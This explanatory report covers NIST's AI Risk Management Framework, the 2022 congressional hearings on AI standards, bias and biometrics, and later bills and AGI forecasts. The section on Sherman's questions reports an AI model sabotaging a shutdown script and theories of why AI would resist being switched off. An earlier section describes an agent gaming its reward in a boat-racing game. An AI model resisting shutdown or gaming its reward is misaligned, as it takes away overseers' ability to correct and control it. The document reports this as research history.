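NIST has added to the framework mainly through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or setting. In July 2024 it published one on generative AI, under an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the framework remained in place because it is based on the 2020 Act, which a president cannot revoke. In April 2026, NIST announced that it was developing a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

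The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Ten months later, FedScoop still described the 2023 framework as the one a new bill would require agencies to use.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* (2026) that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so NIST's statutory duty is still to maintain a framework for artificial intelligence. But NIST's general web page on the subject is now titled *Super intelligence*.

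Colorado and Texas passed laws that gave companies a legal reason to adopt the framework but did not require it. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as originally passed, required organizations using such systems to have a risk management program and named the AI RMF as one model for it. A company that found and fixed its own violation could also use compliance with the framework as a defense. Colorado later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a similar defense to companies that discover a violation through internal review and substantially follow NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework.

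Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the federal government to go further with its own systems. He first attempted this in January 2024 with the House companion to a bill by Senators Mark Warner and Jerry Moran. Axios' *Senate NIST AI bill gets House companion* (2024) reported that industry groups and academics supported the bill, partly because they thought the government should set an example. The bill did not become law.

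Lieu tried again on May 14, 2026, with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer. The official record of H.R. 8819, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), gives its purpose as requiring federal agencies to use the AI RMF. Under a March 2026 draft, the bill would do this indirectly, by having NIST write standards for agencies and their contractors, including minimum requirements, that were consistent with the framework. Once NIST judged a standard ready for wide use, it would send the standard to the Secretary of Commerce to issue under an existing law on federal computer standards. National security systems would be exempt.

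Lieu's bill, H.R. 8819, would answer part of the task force's complaint by giving agencies specific requirements to meet. It would bind private companies only in their work for the government. The House referred the bill to the Science Committee, which had taken no action on it as of mid-2026. The bill was not among the ten at the committee's June 2026 markup, where members voted 29 to 0 to approve the CREATE AI Act, on national AI research resources.

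## NIST before the committee in 2022

NIST officials testified in March, June and September 2022 at Science Committee hearings on AI or closely related technology. Members had long since settled that NIST would write the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The agency was already drafting it, but members could still influence its contents.

### Technical standards, March 17

The Research and Technology Subcommittee's hearing on technical standards took place the day NIST released the first full draft of the AI RMF. A technical standard is an agreed specification or method of measurement. Without a standard for bias, two companies could each report that their hiring software is fair and mean different things by it.

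James Olthoff, NIST's acting director, told members in *Setting the Standards* (Olthoff, 2022) that nearly 570 of NIST's technical staff, more than a quarter of the total, worked with over 300 standards organizations. He gave no separate figure for AI, but he listed it among the national priorities for which industry might not produce standards in time if left to organize itself. He said NIST could bring companies and researchers together to start the work in such fields.

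Alissa Cooper of the network equipment company Cisco preferred to let the market decide when a technology was ready. She said governments should avoid, for example, setting standards for measuring bias in AI too early. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer for standards organizations, said industry starts work on a standard when it can make money from it, according to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Setting the Standards* (2023).

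That works well for wireless networks, where every company sells more if the products work together. But a standard test for bias may show that a company's product is worse than its rivals', so companies have less reason to agree on one. Members did not pursue the point. Much of the hearing was about proposals for more federal control over standards work, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) linked to worries about China and the European Union.

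### Face recognition, June 29

Bill Foster's Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee held the hearing on biometrics, the use of faces, fingerprints and other physical traits to identify people. Foster said face recognition had become dramatically more accurate across demographic groups, and he wanted to discuss privacy instead. Charles Romine, who ran NIST's information technology laboratory, gave no accuracy figures in his written testimony.

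NIST's best-known figures on face recognition come from a December 2019 report by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka. They tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The gap varied greatly between algorithms.

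Romine (2022), in *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics*, explained that the privacy risk depends on how an organization stores and uses biometric data. A phone that checks its owner's face against a copy stored on the phone creates less risk than a central database. Hackers may break into the database, or its owner may use the faces for unexpected purposes.

Candice Wright of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 18 of the 24 largest agencies used face recognition, most commonly to unlock phones. Some agencies first told her office that their staff did not use outside systems, but then polled them and found that they did. The transcript is in the House Science Committee's *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics* (2023).

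Johnson used her opening statement to promote a bill directing NIST to work on performance standards for biometric systems. Congress included provisions on these standards in the CHIPS and Science Act six weeks later. The House had passed its version before the hearing, so the witnesses did not prompt the provisions.

### The charter for September 29

Before the hearing on trustworthy AI, committee staff set out the main risks in the House Science Committee's charter. They began with harmful bias, which NIST divides into three kinds:

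- **Systemic bias** comes from institutions and history, such as a bank's long record of turning down applicants from one neighborhood.
- **Statistical and computational bias** comes from unrepresentative data. A face recognition system trained mostly on light-skinned faces will do badly on darker ones.
- **Human bias** comes from systematic errors in people's thinking. It can affect the people who design a system and those who interpret its results.

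Staff also raised the opacity that Erik Brynjolfsson had described in 2019. A neural network multiplies and adds its inputs through so many layers that researchers could not usefully explain its decisions. According to the charter, making algorithms more explainable has often made them less accurate. Staff cited a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for this claim, but Rudin called the trade-off a myth. She wanted people to make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand from the start.

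Staff described two main safety problems. A system may fail in unfamiliar conditions, as a self-driving car might on roads unlike those it was built for. It may also do what its designers specified but not what they intended, which staff called misspecification. Their example was YouTube's recommendation system, which they said was set to maximize engagement and unintentionally sent users to extremist videos.

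This was a poor choice, because the study they cited does not support it. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans and found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos. OpenAI had published a clearer case of misspecification in 2016. Its researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The AI learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

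### Tabassi's testimony

Elham Tabassi told the subcommittee that NIST would publish version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, which it did. Randy Feenstra of Iowa, the subcommittee's ranking member, asked how one framework could apply to many industries. Tabassi used cancer-screening software as an example, according to the House Science Committee's transcript.

The software first has to be accurate. But its users also need to know whether it works less well for some groups of patients, whether an attack or an unusual input could make it fail, and whether somebody could work out from the model whose medical data it was trained on. If the software finds a cancer, it should be able to show why. A doctor, a technician and a patient would each need a different explanation.

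An organization has to weigh these qualities together because improving one can damage another. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that a common method of protecting the privacy of training data reduced accuracy most for groups that were underrepresented in the data. A hospital that used this method to protect patient records could therefore end up with a tool that was less accurate for minority patients. In her written testimony, Tabassi offered no formula for settling such conflicts and said only that the tolerance for error drops as the possible harm grows.

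She said that most attempts to reduce bias dealt with data and algorithms and overlooked human and institutional causes. NIST was starting a trial project on bias in lending decisions, but she described its current work as a small part of the research needed to test whether AI systems are trustworthy.

Charles Isbell, the dean of computing at Georgia Tech, gave an example of an institutional cause. Most states use software somewhere in their criminal justice systems to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. He said it actually predicts whether the person will be arrested and convicted again. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another with the same amount of crime, they will make more arrests there, and the software will rate its residents as riskier. If the police respond with still more patrols, the next version will be trained on even more lopsided data.

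### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce whether business would support a law regulating AI. Crenshaw said prescriptive regulation was premature, although the Chamber wanted a national privacy law. He argued that voluntary guidance could still have "some teeth", since agencies can act against a company that falsely claims to follow it. But a company can avoid that risk by making no such claim.

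Don Beyer asked Tabassi whether it was naive to think guidance could stay voluntary indefinitely. She replied that organizations would adopt the framework if they found it valuable, and that those that had helped write it would be more committed to it. She also noted that NIST was not a regulator. Beyer said he knew that, and that the question would eventually come back to Congress.

Navrina Singh, the founder of Credo AI, wanted government standards that required companies to disclose how their systems behaved. Her clients did not know what a good result looked like. Some had written reports on their own systems but would not share them widely, because they could not tell how their competitors would compare. Credo AI sold tools for assessing AI, so it would probably have gained from such a requirement. But the problem was real, because the first company to publish its error rates can look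 worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Requiring both to publish removes that disadvantage.

Isbell also thought legislation was needed. He told Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, that people whose data had been misused needed a way to seek redress, and that industry would not create one on its own.

Crenshaw's view has largely prevailed in Congress, which has passed no general law regulating AI companies. The European Union passed one in 2024, the AI Act, which was still a proposal when staff described it in the charter.

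### Whether oversight was keeping up

Foster thought the complexity of AI behavior was growing much faster than anyone's ability to categorize and regulate it. A regulator can test software that calculates credit scores from a fixed set of data, he said, because it can do only so many things. But an AI agent that learns from other agents has a far larger range of possible behavior, and Foster did not see how anyone could explain what it would do in every situation.

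Isbell agreed. "The problems that we're talking about are exponential," he said. "All of our solutions are linear." But he thought recent work on fairness, accountability and education had brought real progress. Singh was more optimistic and said experts were beginning to agree on how to assess AI in particular settings.

She addressed agreement on methods, but Foster had asked whether the methods could keep up with the technology. Events soon supported Foster's concern, as OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the hearing and NIST did not publish its generative AI profile until July 2024.

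### Sherman's questions

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who was not on the subcommittee, joined the hearing to ask about the second half of the century. He said that the last time a new level of intelligence appeared on Earth, it had gone badly for the Neanderthals. He also submitted an article he had written 22 years earlier about engineered intelligence as a "successor species".

He asked who was working on ways to get useful computers without general intelligence, self-awareness or what he called ambition, meaning a survival instinct. He said that even the dumbest worm seemed to care if someone tried to kill it, while the smartest computers did not care if someone unplugged them.

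Tabassi said she was not aware of such research at NIST or elsewhere. Isbell said that people discussed these questions all the time, but he knew of no large research agenda on preventing general intelligence, partly because nobody knew how to build it. He added that researchers framed their work more simply, as preventing harm, rather than in terms of self-awareness or survival instincts.

Isbell was largely right about preventing general intelligence, since several leading laboratories were trying to create it. But both witnesses missed research on survival instincts that was more than a decade old. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it were not conscious and did not fear death, because it could not achieve the goal afterward.

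Other researchers had looked for ways to remove that reason. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley modeled a robot that is unsure whether a person would want it to take some action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Call the action's value to the person *U*, and let switching off be worth zero. If the person always knows and chooses what is best for them, the three options have these expected values:

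- Acting at once: E[*U*]
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting the person decide: E[max(*U*, 0)]

The last value is never lower than the other two. Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). Letting the person decide is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. So the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

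The argument has limits. A robot that is certain of what the person wants gains nothing by waiting, and if the person makes mistakes, the robot may do better by ignoring that person. The model also didn't include a method for training a large neural network to behave this way, but it was the kind of technical work Sherman was asking about. In August 2022, a month before the hearing, OpenAI had also published an outline of its research on aligning AI with human intentions.

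Sherman was right that few people were working on the problem. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000.

His remark about unplugging computers has held up less well. In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model some math problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. It may have done so because it had learned in training to finish tasks despite obstacles, and not because it wanted to survive. That would be close to what Omohundro had predicted.

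### When general AI might arrive

Tabassi told Sherman it was hard to say when or whether general AI would arrive. Committee staff were more definite in the charter, where they wrote that it was "likely decades away". That was a common view at the time. In a survey that summer by the research group AI Impacts, machine learning researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059.

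Forecasts made in 2026 vary widely. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

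Outside forecasters expected a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happened this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

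Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since "minimal AGI" is a much lower bar than beating top professionals in every such occupation. Hassabis and Legg also know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, though their company benefits from high expectations. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before several major advances later that year, so its forecast dates may already be too late. The staff's estimate could still be right for the most demanding definitions, but "likely" now looks too confident.

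### What followed the hearing

Stevens closed the hearing by suggesting that the subcommittee could hold more sessions on parts of the subject, but she announced no bill. The Congress ended three months later, and Republicans took control of the House. In October 2023, when Lucas chaired the committee, two of its subcommittees questioned Tabassi again at a joint hearing on managing AI risk.

Ross asked whether NIST was considering artists whose work companies had used to train image generators without permission or payment. Tabassi said NIST had received comments about this and would discuss it in future drafts. In version 1.0 of the AI RMF, NIST wrote that training data may be subject to copyright and that its use should follow intellectual property law. Ross's question may have had a small effect on this wording, but the public comments came first and are enough to explain it.

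Beyer already doubted voluntary guidance when he came to the hearing. He acted on those doubts in January 2024, when he co-sponsored Ted Lieu's first bill to make federal agencies use the framework, and he joined Lieu again on the 2026 version.

NIST later took up some of the work Sherman had asked about. In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute at the agency to test advanced models, and Tabassi became its chief technology officer. The institute was part of the administration's response to the rapid progress that followed ChatGPT, and nothing in the public record connects it to Sherman's questions. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.
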